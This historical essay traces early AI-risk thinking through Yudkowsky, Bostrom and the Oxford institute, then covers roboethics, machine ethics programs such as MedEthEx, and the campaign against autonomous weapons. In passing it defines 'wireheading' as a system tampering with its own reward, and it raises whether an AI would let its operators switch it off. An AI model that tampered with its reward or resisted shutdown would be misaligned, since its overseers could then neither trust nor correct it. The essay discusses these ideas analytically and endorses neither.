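In 2008 Yudkowsky explained in a series of autobiographical blog posts what had changed his mind. In the 1990s he had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it. On that view a superhuman machine needed no safeguards, and every year of delay meant deaths that it could have prevented. Around 2000 he began considering how to give a machine morals, as insurance in case there was no objectively right answer for it to discover. While working on this, he found that he couldn't say how intelligence alone would make a machine kind. Over the next few years he came to think of an AI as a process that steers the world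 towards whatever goal it has. He concluded that his original plan might have killed everybody if it had succeeded.

Bostrom had already made part of this argument in his 1998 comment. He called it a mistake to expect that a sufficiently intelligent being would revolt and choose a worthier purpose, and he saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence turning the universe's matter into park benches. But he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one, and thought a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless somebody made a serious mistake. Yudkowsky eventually decided that this mistake would happen by default. In 2003 Bostrom published the version that became famous, with paperclips instead of park benches. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Sandberg and Yudkowsky each now think they may have invented the paperclip example.

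If intelligence is skill at reaching goals, then we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence. This argument holds up well, but it doesn't show how hard it is to give a machine a decent goal, or to correct it afterwards. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky learned after 2000 and still think that patient engineers would manage both.

His own view became steadily more pessimistic. The institute changed its official purpose in 2007, as part of a longer shift from creating friendly AI to reducing the danger from unfriendly AI. Mindplex reports that by 2026 he regarded Friendly AI as a failed project and wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it.

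### Money, summits and blogs

The Extropians had very little money. More apparently wrote, in a comment under an article in the newsletter Roots of Progress, that this was before Silicon Valley gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement. For some years the Singularity Institute was little more than a way for Yudkowsky to do his research.

In 2004 the institute hired an executive director, Tyler Emerson, who recruited Bostrom and others as advisers. In February 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave it $100,000. Muehlhauser dated the institute's real birth to that gift. He also named Thiel among the participants in the early online discussions, so the money may have come from inside the network.

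Later in 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a public conference that became annual. The institute's members could meet recruits there, some of them rich, and Muehlhauser credits the summits with much of its access to academics, business leaders and other influential people.

Overcoming Bias, a blog about human reasoning, opened in November 2006 with Hanson as its best-known author. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily for a couple of years on probability, cognitive biases, quantum mechanics, morality and AI. LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009, started with his posts.

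People usually learn to handle a new technology by trial and error. If the first superhuman machine could kill everyone, people would have to get it right in advance by thinking, and Yudkowsky believed that most people thought badly about such things. He therefore spent a lot of time trying to teach people to reason better in general. This also attracted readers with no prior interest in AI. Someone could arrive for the essays on bias, or for the Harry Potter novel that Yudkowsky wrote to teach the same lessons, and be discussing machine goals six months later.

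### An institute at Oxford

Bostrom brought these questions into academia. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give transhumanism a more respectable academic form than it had on the Extropians list. He finished a doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000, taught and did research at Yale, then moved to Oxford. Beard and Torres treat his 2002 paper on existential risks as the start of a unified field, because earlier authors had mostly studied one threat at a time.

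Bostrom's chance came through James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, repeats the institute's own legend that Bostrom got a seat next to Martin at a donors' dinner. A small part of the money paid for a few researchers for three years. One of the first was Sandberg, whom Bostrom knew from the Extropians, and both men lodged in the philosopher Derek Parfit's house.

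The Future of Humanity Institute at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, and it also did some research on insurance as a condition of funding from a reinsurance company. But it invited Yudkowsky to a workshop, and in 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited and which included two chapters by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had no degree, but he was able to publish his fears about AI in an academic book through people he had met on a mailing list.

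Bostrom protected his staff from ordinary academic duties. They did not have to teach, and over time felt less pressure to publish in journals. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued peer-reviewed papers, whereas the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". This attracted unusual people to the institute but gave the faculty little reason to value it.

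The institute's relationship with the university lasted nineteen years and got much worse towards the end. The staff invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had to read and write to get one small grant paid into their account. The university froze the institute's hiring in late 2020 and closed it on 16 April 2024. It told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. Former staff suspected hostility in the faculty, but one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions in a more conventional way under the same faculty, stayed open after it closed.

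These accounts come mostly from the institute's side. Sandberg (2024) warns in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that his history will be biased. The university gave Ough only a short general statement, and Ough's magazine receives money from the institute's biggest donor.

### A private language

Yudkowsky named the SL4 list after his scale of how much strangeness a person could hear about without alarm. People at Shock Level 4, the highest, could discuss the Singularity calmly. Newcomers could tell from the name what members expected of them, but a professor of computer science would not have understood it.

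The members needed words for things that nobody else discussed. A "seed AI" was a machine designed to improve itself, a "hard takeoff" was a very fast intelligence explosion, and "wireheading" meant a system tampering with its own reward instead of earning it. Burden et al. credit the online communities and research centres of this period with helping to standardise the field's terms. Anyone who had learned them could join an argument without first going back over Good's work.

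Other terms duplicated ones that researchers already had. In "Creating Friendly AI", a long 2001 work, Yudkowsky wrote of "supergoals" and "subgoals" where philosophers would have said final and instrumental goals, and he discussed goal systems without mentioning utility functions, the standard way of representing what an agent prefers. He hardly cited anyone, and as late as January 2006 he explained that, as far as he could tell, "there are no existing major works to cite". Muehlhauser, who admired the work, later listed about thirty authors whom Yudkowsky could have cited, including Good and those who wrote the standard AI textbook.

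Most AI researchers who opened "Creating Friendly AI" would have had little reason to read on, because it used unfamiliar words, contained few familiar names and had no journal's approval. Those who praised it, such as Ben Goertzel and Drexler, already moved in the same circles. Yudkowsky and three colleagues did technical research between 2005 and 2007 but published almost none of it, partly because they feared speeding up the arrival of dangerous machines. The old Extropian debates were also hard to find, because the site that held the archive excluded search engines. Around 2012 a member, Wei Dai, put up a copy that they could index.

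Philosophers and computer scientists were by then studying machine ethics, but they and the futurists mostly ignored one another, to the detriment of both. "Creating Friendly AI" dealt with problems the academics had largely left alone, such as a system that rewrites itself, and the academics could have saved the futurists from reinventing a good deal. On LessWrong, one programmer complained that Yudkowsky did not write practical software, and that ten years of it would have shown him daily how often careful-sounding reasoning fails. The programmer also thought the forum's members imagined an AI comparing the results of every possible action, when any real system has far too many actions to compare and must find shortcuts. That is a serious objection to a particular picture of AI, and the futurists could not hear such objections from researchers who had no contact with them.

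The insiders could laugh at themselves. One reader told Muehlhauser that his history had reduced the reader's hero worship of Yudkowsky "by between 20% to 40%". Members of the group often put numbers on their opinions in this way. Muehlhauser tried to make the institute more conventional. It adopted its first strategic plan and started its first donor database, and in March 2012 it had more peer-reviewed publications due out that year than it had produced from 2001 to 2011.

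### The charge of eugenics

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a message he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was 23. Torres had found the message and was about to make it public. In it Bostrom had claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people, as an example of an offensively blunt statement that he thought true. He had also used a racial slur to describe how others would hear that statement. In the apology he called the message disgusting and repudiated it completely, but declined to take a position on whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Oxford suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

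In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that the wish to build artificial general intelligence descends from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, through transhumanists who hoped to improve the human species, and that racist and ableist attitudes came with that hope. They also argued that talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps companies avoid answering for the harm their systems do now.

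Some people who fear AI catastrophe also worry about the Extropians' continuing influence. In Tech Tonic, a Financial Times podcast, Gebru and Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, each explained why it worries them.

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist of the left, objected in 2023 that the acronym makes something like a conspiracy out of people who disagree about politics and much else. The 2026 reunion that Mindplex covered supports his point about disagreement. More, Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky had all been prominent Extropians. Yudkowsky told the others that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, and More answered that failing to build it would leave everyone to die of old age. Vita-More said, "We're not aligned." Their shared origins did not lead these four to the same views on AI, but all of them still take superhuman machines very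 seriously, and that may be part of what Gebru and Torres object to.

Transhumanists also reply that the old eugenicists used the state to decide who could have children, whereas transhumanists want individuals to choose enhancements for themselves. Critics answer that free choices in a prejudiced society can produce much the same result. The dispute about enhancement is real, but resolving it would not show whether an AI would let its operators switch it off.

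Wiener worried about machines that people can't stop in time, and he had no interest in posthumans. The jurist Richard Posner discussed the danger from AI in a 2004 book, and he seems to have reached the idea independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. People with such different outlooks can accept the argument, so it doesn't depend on transhumanism, and discrediting the Extropians makes it neither weaker nor stronger.

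The criticism does much more damage to the way Bostrom defined his subject. Beard and Torres quote his definition of an existential risk, which covers extinction and also anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. One of his categories, the "crunch", is a future in which humanity survives but never develops into posthumanity. A reader who doesn't want to become posthuman might call that a good outcome. Bostrom also argued from an estimate that computers in our supercluster of galaxies could support about 10<sup>38</sup> simulated people per century. On a utilitarian view that counts possible people in full, losing them would outweigh almost any harm to people alive today. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who will never exist can ignore that figure and still object to the death of everyone now living. But ignoring it changes how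 much present suffering they would accept to make extinction slightly less likely.

The origins also affect how far we should trust the early believers. People who longed for superhuman machines had a motive to believe they were possible and would arrive soon, so their agreement about dates was weak evidence, but they had no such motive to believe the machines would be deadly. Yudkowsky gave up a hope he had built his life around, which makes his conversion a little more credible, although it also made his own work more important.

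Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on their historical claims. Engineers test a system against a description of what it is supposed to do, and nobody can write that description for a machine meant to do everything. They conclude that researchers should give up on artificial general intelligence and build systems for defined tasks. Yudkowsky also wants people to stop trying to build superhuman machines, although he believes they are possible and Gebru and Torres regard them as imaginary.

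## The roboticists and philosophers who founded robot ethics, 2002 to 2012

Gianmarco Veruggio, who worked for Italy's National Research Council in Genoa and had built underwater robots there, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. He worried mostly about robots with defined tasks, such as cleaning floors, helping surgeons or keeping old people company. He was president of the Scuola di Robotica, a non-profit association to which Fiorella Operto also belonged, and the two of them set out to create a field by inviting people to meetings.

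This worked quickly. By the spring of 2006 roboethics had a committee in an international society of robotics engineers, and had been the subject of a workshop at that society's main conference and a week-long, European-funded meeting. The futurists around Yudkowsky had been organising for longer but had nothing comparable inside the AI profession. Veruggio already belonged to the profession he wanted to persuade, and he wasn't asking anyone in it to stop work.

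### Two days in Sanremo

The First International Symposium on Roboethics took place on 30 and 31 January 2004 at Villa Nobel in Sanremo. The organisers' final report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), names two partners, the laboratory of Paolo Dario, a roboticist at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, and a theological institute in Rome, which was involved through José María Galván, a priest and professor of theology. Galván had already spoken about the ethics of technology at a robotics workshop in Tokyo in 2001.

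Hirochika Inoue, a pioneer of humanoid robots, led a delegation from Japan. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and the physicist Sidney Perkowitz came from the United States, and Brian Duffy came from a research laboratory in Dublin. Philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists also took part. The organisers gave no headcount or budget in their report, but they thanked the Sanremo casino for paying for the gala dinner and Telecom Italia for supplying telephone lines for the press office. Local students interpreted for the speakers.

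The organisers were good at getting official attention. They announced the symposium at a press conference in the Italian Senate, the President of the Republic sent a telegram, and the national television news covered it. Fondazione Bassetti (2004), the website of an Italian foundation concerned with responsibility in innovation, carried a notice because the Scuola di Robotica had written to the foundation about the event. After a later workshop, the association also wrote to a mailing list for humanities scholars, asking anyone interested to get in touch (Humanist Discussion Group, *19.704 on roboethics*, 2006).

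Two offers at the closing round table mattered more than the telegram. Kazuo Tanie was president of the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, and proposed that the society set up a committee. Henrik Christensen coordinated EURON, an EU-funded network of European robotics laboratories, and proposed a workshop. Both men were in a position to carry out their proposals, though neither was obviously one of the discontented high-status people Frickel and Gross describe.

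The IEEE society created its Technical Committee on Roboethics the same year, with Tanie, Dario and Arkin as members. They organised a workshop in Barcelona on 18 April 2005, during the society's International Conference on Robotics and Automation. IRI, a robotics institute in Barcelona, preserves the programme in *Roboethics*, a chronology of the field. Arkin spoke on warfare, Dario on bionic implants, Galván on theology and Atsuo Takanishi on how Japanese and Europeans see robots. Takanori Shibata, who designed a furry robot seal for therapy, spoke on artificial emotional creatures. Five of the eight speakers worked in Italy, so the field was less international than its list of countries suggests.

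The same conference hosted further workshops in Rome in 2007, Kobe in 2009 and Shanghai in 2011. Engineers who became uneasy about robots could now discuss their concerns at a conference in their own field every couple of years.

The name "roboethics" also helped the field, as "bioethics" had helped an earlier one. Veruggio chose it partly because it resembled "bioethics", and he believed that naming a thing gives it a kind of reality.

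### The argument from nuclear physics

In *The Birth of Roboethics*, a paper for the Barcelona workshop, Veruggio (2005) argued that roboticists should work out their ethics before anything went badly wrong. He thought robotics was becoming as important as nuclear physics and genetic engineering, where researchers had faced the ethical consequences of their work only under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events". The public in many countries then demanded strict controls or a complete halt.

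Some nuclear physicists worried about atomic weapons well before Hiroshima. Leo Szilard asked colleagues in 1939 to keep their results on chain reactions secret, and in June 1945 a committee under James Franck urged the American government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They had thought about the ethics in time but did not get their way, because the decision belonged to a government at war. If robotics resembles nuclear physics, early discussion among roboticists may change very little, especially about weapons.

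Genetic engineering is a more encouraging precedent, though its history also contradicts part of what Veruggio said about it. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules before anyone had been hurt. Unlike the physicists of 1945, they controlled their own laboratories.

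The harms also differ in kind, because an atomic bomb does obvious damage at once, while most of the harms that Veruggio feared from robots, such as old people having too little human company, would arrive gradually. Waiting for a disaster is therefore an even worse plan in robotics, because there may never be one that everybody recognises. Acting early is also harder, since nobody can be sure which harms to prepare for. The British writer David Collingridge had described this dilemma in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, it has become difficult to change.

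Veruggio also had his profession's interests in mind. Public fear could hold up research, and he and Operto defined roboethics partly as a way to "promote and encourage the development of Robotics". That aim helps explain why engineers welcomed his argument when they had resented Weizenbaum's.

### A week in Genoa

In 2005 EURON agreed to fund a workshop to draw up a plan for the new subject. After a change of date and place, it ran in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006) explains that the organisers chose participants for their involvement in earlier meetings on the subject, their "cross-cultural attitude" and their interest in applied ethics. These criteria were sensible for a working party, but they excluded roboticists who saw no point in the subject.

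IRI says about 50 people came, though the number is a little uncertain. The resulting document, Veruggio's *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006), credits contributions from "more than 50 scientists and technologists", who may not all have been in Genoa. Veruggio's conference paper from that December, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, repeats the figure both for the contributors and for a second group of experts from Europe, the United States and Japan who had offered to comment afterwards.

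The contributors considered only developments they could reasonably foresee within ten years. They sorted robots by the problems each kind would cause in society, and for each kind they listed benefits, problems and recommendations.

| Kind of robot | Some of the harms listed | Some of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Unpredictable behaviour, lost jobs, emotional attachment, use as a means of controlling people | Limits on autonomy that operators can impose, a flight recorder, an identification number |
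| Factory robots | Lost jobs, technical failures | Retraining for workers |
| Home servants and intelligent homes | Lost privacy, addiction, unclear liability | Privacy law, checks on the mental health of lonely people |
| Networked robots | Hacking, dependence on complex systems | New standards for tolerating faults |
| Outdoor robots on land, at sea, in the air and in space | Overexploitation of the planet, conversion into weapons | Research on the effects on nature |
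| Medical robots | Cost, fatal breakdowns during surgery | Joint committees with bioethicists |
| Military robots | Failure to cope with the confusion of combat, unclear liability | Public debate, working groups on international rules |
| Toys, teaching and entertainment robots | Confusion of real and artificial, attachment to sexual robots | Psychologists to monitor the effects on children |

The recommendation about the flight recorder is the strongest example of the method. A robot that learns can do things its designers did not predict. If it drops a patient, the hospital, the manufacturer and the programmer can blame one another. A record of what its sensors detected and which action it selected would at least give a court evidence to examine, and nobody has to decide whether the robot is a moral agent before fitting a recorder.

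The method's weakness is that the contributors did not rank the problems. The loss of factory jobs appears in the same kind of list as technical faults, with no estimate of how likely or how bad either would be. The document could not have helped a minister with money for only one problem decide which to choose.

Its forecast for the decade to 2016 was fairly accurate on networked devices, privacy and drones, but less so on humanoids. The contributors expected humanoids to work as babysitters, office clerks and museum guides, and thought people might sometimes mistake them for humans. They also wrote that robotics had not yet had to deal with "dramatic situations". That was only partly true, since a factory robot had killed a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979, and Veruggio had mentioned in Barcelona that intelligent weapons already killed people.

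### Why the roadmap left out consciousness and superhuman AI

The founders knew about the larger fears. Veruggio's Barcelona paper cites Bill Joy's article and a warning about thinking robots that copy themselves from Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The roadmap includes nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall's view that robots will become a new species, morally better than people. It also lists Bostrom's World Transhumanist Association among organisations useful for dialogue on ethics.

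The contributors nevertheless called it premature to examine consciousness, free will, dignity or emotions in robots, because these lay beyond the ten-year limit and because the roadmap's subject was the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. In *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, an interview with Veruggio and Operto a few years later, Veruggio added a moral reason, saying that people should secure human rights for all human beings before discussing rights for robots.

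He also thought much of the talk about robot minds rested on a confusion of words. People say that a robot has intelligence or shows emotion, and then draw conclusions that hold only for human intelligence or emotion. He proposed marking the robot versions with a star, so that a robot would be said to have intelligence*. He thought roboticists had to take the magic out of robots, including the idea that they might rebel, as eighteenth-century scientists had done for electricity.

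These are good reasons for setting aside robot rights, but they don't deal with superhuman AI. A machine with intelligence* pursuing a badly chosen goal* could do just as much damage as one with intelligence and goals in the ordinary sense. Veruggio accepted part of this. He warned, much as Wiener had, that learning robots would behave unpredictably, and he thought people might have to limit the robots' autonomy.

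So the report left out later dangers mainly because of its ten-year limit. That limit is reasonable for a committee that wants to advise on privacy in the home, because rules written for the machines of 2050 would probably be useless. But it excludes every later danger, whatever its size, and is no evidence that those dangers are unreal. IRI's chronology, which is more recent, includes them in a third and "more speculative" branch of the subject, covering robot rights and the protection of human interests if general AI appears.

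### Three attitudes among roboticists, and no count

Veruggio and Operto often divided roboticists into three groups by their attitude to ethics. The first group was not interested, because they saw their work as purely technical and felt no social or moral responsibility for it. The second cared about short-term questions, such as whether a robot respects social conventions or helps the elderly. The third thought about long-term questions.

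The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui drew up the classification after listening to two days of debate in Sanremo. Neither she nor Veruggio and Operto reported how many roboticists held each attitude, and a count at an ethics symposium would have underrepresented those with no interest in ethics. *References and further reading*, Lancaster University's bibliography on robots, lists a 2005 survey of 2,000 people by Cerqui and Kai Arras on whether people want to share their lives and bodies with robots, but the survey's title doesn't suggest that the respondents were roboticists.

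Cerqui's example of a "long-term" concern was the digital divide between rich and poor countries, and between young and old. The roboticists she had in mind wondered whether they should develop robots differently to make them more useful to the poor. She was not describing people who feared superhuman machines. But the IRI version refers only to ethical questions that may arise in the long term, so someone who reads the classification there could easily conclude that some roboticists in 2004 were worried about AI catastrophe.

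Cerqui also criticised the short-term group. She observed that people who ask whether a robot is good or bad tend to judge it by the current values of industrialised countries. Her remark applied to much of the field, whose meetings took place in Europe and East Asia and drew mostly on Italy, Japan and the United States.

### A program for the patient who refuses his medicine

Machine ethics developed at about the same time, mainly in the United States. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, organised a symposium on it with Chris Armen in November 2005. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main US professional society for AI researchers, hosted it. The Andersons wanted a program that could reason about duties, and AAAI's members were used to the idea that a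 program could reason about medicine or chess.

Their best-known early program, MedEthEx, dealt with a dilemma that nurses often face when a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment. The nurse must decide whether to accept the refusal or try once more to change the patient's mind.

The Andersons started from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties and that any of them can give way to a weightier one. Ross offered no formula for deciding which duty wins. The Andersons therefore had the program learn one from cases on which ethicists agreed:

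1. For each option, a person scores three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. The scale runs from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.
2. An ethicist says which option is right.
3. The program searches for a rule that picks out every case in which the nurse should try again, and no case in which she should accept the refusal.

In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life because he has an irrational fear of medicines. The ethicist says the nurse should try again to persuade him. In another, a patient with the same illness refuses the same antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs, and the ethicist says the nurse should accept his decision. Death is equally likely in both cases, so the rule must consider how far the decision is really the patient's own, as well as the harm.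 From cases with milder consequences, the program then learns how much must be at stake before the nurse should try again.

The program derived the rule that a nurse should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. For example, a patient might refuse a pill that would only slightly ease his cold, because he has heard a false rumour about it. His decision is not fully autonomous, but he loses only a small benefit, so under the rule the nurse should accept his refusal. The Andersons believed that nobody had stated this principle explicitly before.

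The rule has the merit of being short enough for hospital staff to read and dispute. But before the program starts, a person has to do the hardest part, which is judging whether a patient's fear is irrational, or whether his faith is his own. Families and doctors quarrel over such judgments. If the ethicists were wrong about the training cases, the program would learn their mistake. This supports Veruggio's view that machine ethics depends on roboethics.

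The Andersons later adapted the method to a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. The robot has to weigh a patient's wish to be left alone against the growing danger of a missed dose, and decide when to tell a doctor. By 2010 they had the system running on a small humanoid robot. It fell far short of general moral judgment, since it could handle only one kind of decision and relied on information that people had prepared for it.

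In *Moral Machines* (2008), Wendell Wallach, a writer on ethics at Yale, and Colin Allen, a philosopher at Indiana University, argued that engineers were already giving machines choices that affect people, so research on machine ethics could not wait for an answer about whether machines can be conscious. They compared two approaches. A designer can write moral rules into a machine from the start, but general rules conflict and are hard to apply. A machine can instead learn from examples, as a child does, but then its designers may not know what it has learned. They expected that useful machines would need both.

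Roboethicists and machine ethicists read one another's work. Moral Machines (2009), a blog with the same name as the book, passed on the interview with Veruggio and Operto, including Veruggio's insistence that roboethics has nothing to do with an "ethical chip". Both groups had also published in the December 2006 issue of the International Review of Information Ethics, which Cerqui co-edited. *The Quest for Roboethics* (Capurro, 2011) reproduces its abstracts. In that issue, the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that a robot ethic should cover the morals built into robots, the conduct of their makers and users, and how people treat robots. John Sullins went further than Veruggio would have liked, arguing that some robots could be moral agents without being persons.

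### Ethicbots and the British principles

In November 2005, while the founders were still planning the Genoa workshop, a European Union project called Ethicbots began studying the ethics of combining people with robots, software agents and bionic devices. It ran until April 2008. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the University of Naples Federico II coordinated the project and the Union's "Science and society" programme funded it. One of its leading figures was Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science who had spoken in Barcelona.

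The researchers worked through cases, including surgical robots, robots that learn, and military robots. For each, they asked what could go wrong technically and compared the result with principles that European governments had already accepted, such as dignity and personal liberty. They recommended that where a person and a robot share control, the person should have the highest rank "compatible with cost-benefit and risk analyses". They also wanted a systematic ethical evaluation of any robot allowed to override people.

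The first recommendation has a large exception. An engineer could argue that a robot that stops a surgeon's hand from slipping does more good if the surgeon can't overrule it. The exception is probably right for that robot, but it means that who is in charge depends on the risk analysis and on who carries it out, not just on the rule.

The participants in Genoa had declined to issue a declaration of principles, on the ground that nobody had given them the authority. A British group had more official backing. In 2010 two public funders of research, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, brought together experts in robotics, law, the arts and social science. Among them were the roboticist Alan Winfield, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Margaret Boden. They wrote five principles, here in summary:

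1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with basic rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots should not deceive vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.
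5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The British group addressed these principles to people, whereas Asimov's laws were for robots to follow. If the night-shift robot dropped a patient, the fifth principle would let the family find out whom to sue. The fourth would forbid the manufacturer to make a lonely patient believe that the robot loves her. The first principle's exception for national security is wide, because most buyers of robots that kill people are governments with that aim.

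The group added seven messages for researchers, which IRI says were meant to encourage responsibility and "thereby gain trust in the work it does". Like Veruggio, the group was concerned about both harm and the reputation of robotics.

### What changed, and whether principles matter

By 2012 the work on robot ethics had influenced researchers more than it had influenced robots. Researchers had a committee, regular workshops and a chapter on roboethics in the standard handbook of robotics. In *Roboethics*, Veruggio (2010) described the subject as crucial for the technical development of robotics as well as for society. Operto was still explaining it to new audiences, as in her conversation with Hankins (2008) before a symposium at Italy's national academy of sciences. Robots that worked differently as a result are much harder to find. In 2017, eleven years after the roadmap had recommended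 a flight recorder, Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka were still making the case for an "ethical black box".

The obvious objection to such principles is that they bind nobody. A company that ignored all five British principles broke no law unless its conduct was already illegal. South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter illustrates the problem. Officials from the country's industry ministry announced it at the 2007 workshop in Rome, but ten years later, according to IRI, no reference to the finished charter could be found.

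Defenders of the principles can reply that they are a first step toward binding rules, since a legislator regulating care robots needs to know which harms to prevent and whom to hold responsible. Principles can then enter technical standards, which gain force when buyers, insurers or regulators require them. The International Organization for Standardization published safety requirements for personal care robots in 2014, and Britain's standards body issued a guide to the ethical design of robots, which Winfield helped to write, in 2016. An EU project on robot law that began in 2012 presented its findings at the European Parliament in 2014, and in 2017 a member of the Parliament presented a report calling for civil law rules on robots.

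The reply shows that principles can lead to rules, but the order of events doesn't prove that they did. Standards committees had been writing safety rules for industrial robots without help from philosophers, and might have written rules for care robots anyway. The British guide is the clearest case of influence, because at least one person worked on both documents, but it too is voluntary.

Veruggio pointed out in 2005 that applicants for European research money already had to describe the ethical issues their projects raised, and that the European Commission reviewed the sensitive ones. Roboticists who ignored this requirement risked losing their grants, which gave funders a more direct way to influence them. The requirement predated the roadmap, so it wasn't a result of roboethics, but it gave reviewers a reason to want a list of harms to ask about.

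## How four academics' concern about armed robots became an international campaign

The 2006 roboethics roadmap recommended public debate and working groups on international rules for military robots. Three years later, governments had still not begun discussing such rules with one another, although every American armed service had included autonomous weapons in its plans since the early 2000s. Four academics worried about this found one another by reading each other's papers. In September 2009 they met for two days in Sheffield, with one joining remotely, and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC).

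Noel Sharkey was a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, well known in the British media. Jürgen Altmann was a physicist in Dortmund who worked on arms control. Peter Asaro was a philosopher at the New School in New York, and Robert Sparrow was a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia. Sharkey told New Scientist that "we seem to be rushing headlong" into autonomous weapons without real concern for civilians.

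Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013), in *Armed military robots*, reprinted the mission statement from that meeting. It called on the international community to start talking urgently about arms control for robots, and it proposed five subjects:

- whether armed robots would make it easier to start a war
- a ban on developing, deploying and using autonomous weapons, on the ground that no machine should make the decision to kill a person
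- limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled drones
- a ban on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles
- a ban on robot weapons in space

### Four objections to autonomous weapons

The founders remembered having "different as well as shared concerns", and their arguments do come apart under pressure.

Sharkey's main objection was that robots could not recognize civilians. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and to call off an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. A robot's sensors may detect a person holding something, but Sharkey thought no programmer could turn "civilian" into instructions for a computer. In his best-known example, a little girl points her ice cream at a robot to offer to share it, and the robot shoots her.

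In his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", Sparrow asked who would be to blame if an autonomous aircraft bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. The programmers could say they had warned the army that the aircraft was unpredictable, the commander could say he had not chosen the target, and nobody could punish the machine in any way that mattered to it. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to answer for each wrongful death, so he concluded that armies should not use such a weapon.

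One reply to Sparrow is that commanders already answer for artillery shells that go astray. His argument depends on a difference between a shell that misses and a machine that selects the wrong people, and that difference grows as machines make more of their own choices. In the journal issue the four founders edited, Thomas Hellström proposed dividing responsibility among makers, operators and the robot. He suggested that it might one day make sense to punish a robot that can learn, though it is hard to see how that would help a bereaved family.

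Asaro thought that a person should always make the decision to kill, however accurate the machine, because that decision requires moral and legal judgement from someone who understands what they are doing. One objection is that people in a war zone might reasonably prefer the weapon that kills fewer civilians, even if no person had considered each shot.

Altmann was most concerned with peace between states, and his objection extended to drones that people fly by remote control. If two hostile navies sent out autonomous ships that had to answer an attack within seconds, and one ship mistook a flash of sunlight for a missile, the fleets could be fighting before either admiral heard about it. Wiener had made much the same argument about speed in 1960. Altmann thought a complete ban on new armed unmanned vehicles might appeal even to the countries that led in making them, if their leaders thought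 far enough ahead, though he conceded that this was unlikely any time soon.

If engineers built a robot that never mistook a civilian for a soldier, much of Sharkey's objection would no longer apply. The problem Sparrow raised would arise less often. Asaro would object as strongly as before, and Altmann might be more worried, because more governments would want the robot.

The group could ask for a discussion without settling these differences. It held a larger workshop in Berlin in September 2010, with money from the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and a German foundation for peace research. A majority there voted for a fuller statement, and 21 participants signed it.

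### Arkin's case for the ethical robot soldier

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who had spoken on warfare at the roboethics workshop in Barcelona, believed that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He started from how soldiers behave. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth reported mistreating one. He argued that a robot would not be frightened or want revenge for a dead friend, and that it could wait until somebody shot at it because it would have no need to protect itself.

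In work that the US Army funded, Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a piece of software between the robot's decision to fire and its gun:

1. The robot's control system proposes an attack.
2. The governor checks the proposal against the laws of war and the orders for that mission. Unless both permit the attack, the robot holds fire.
3. The governor estimates the damage to civilians and looks for a weapon or an aim that would cause less. If the damage would still be excessive, the robot holds fire.
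4. If an attack does more harm than the governor expected, another component restricts the robot's weapons for the rest of the mission.

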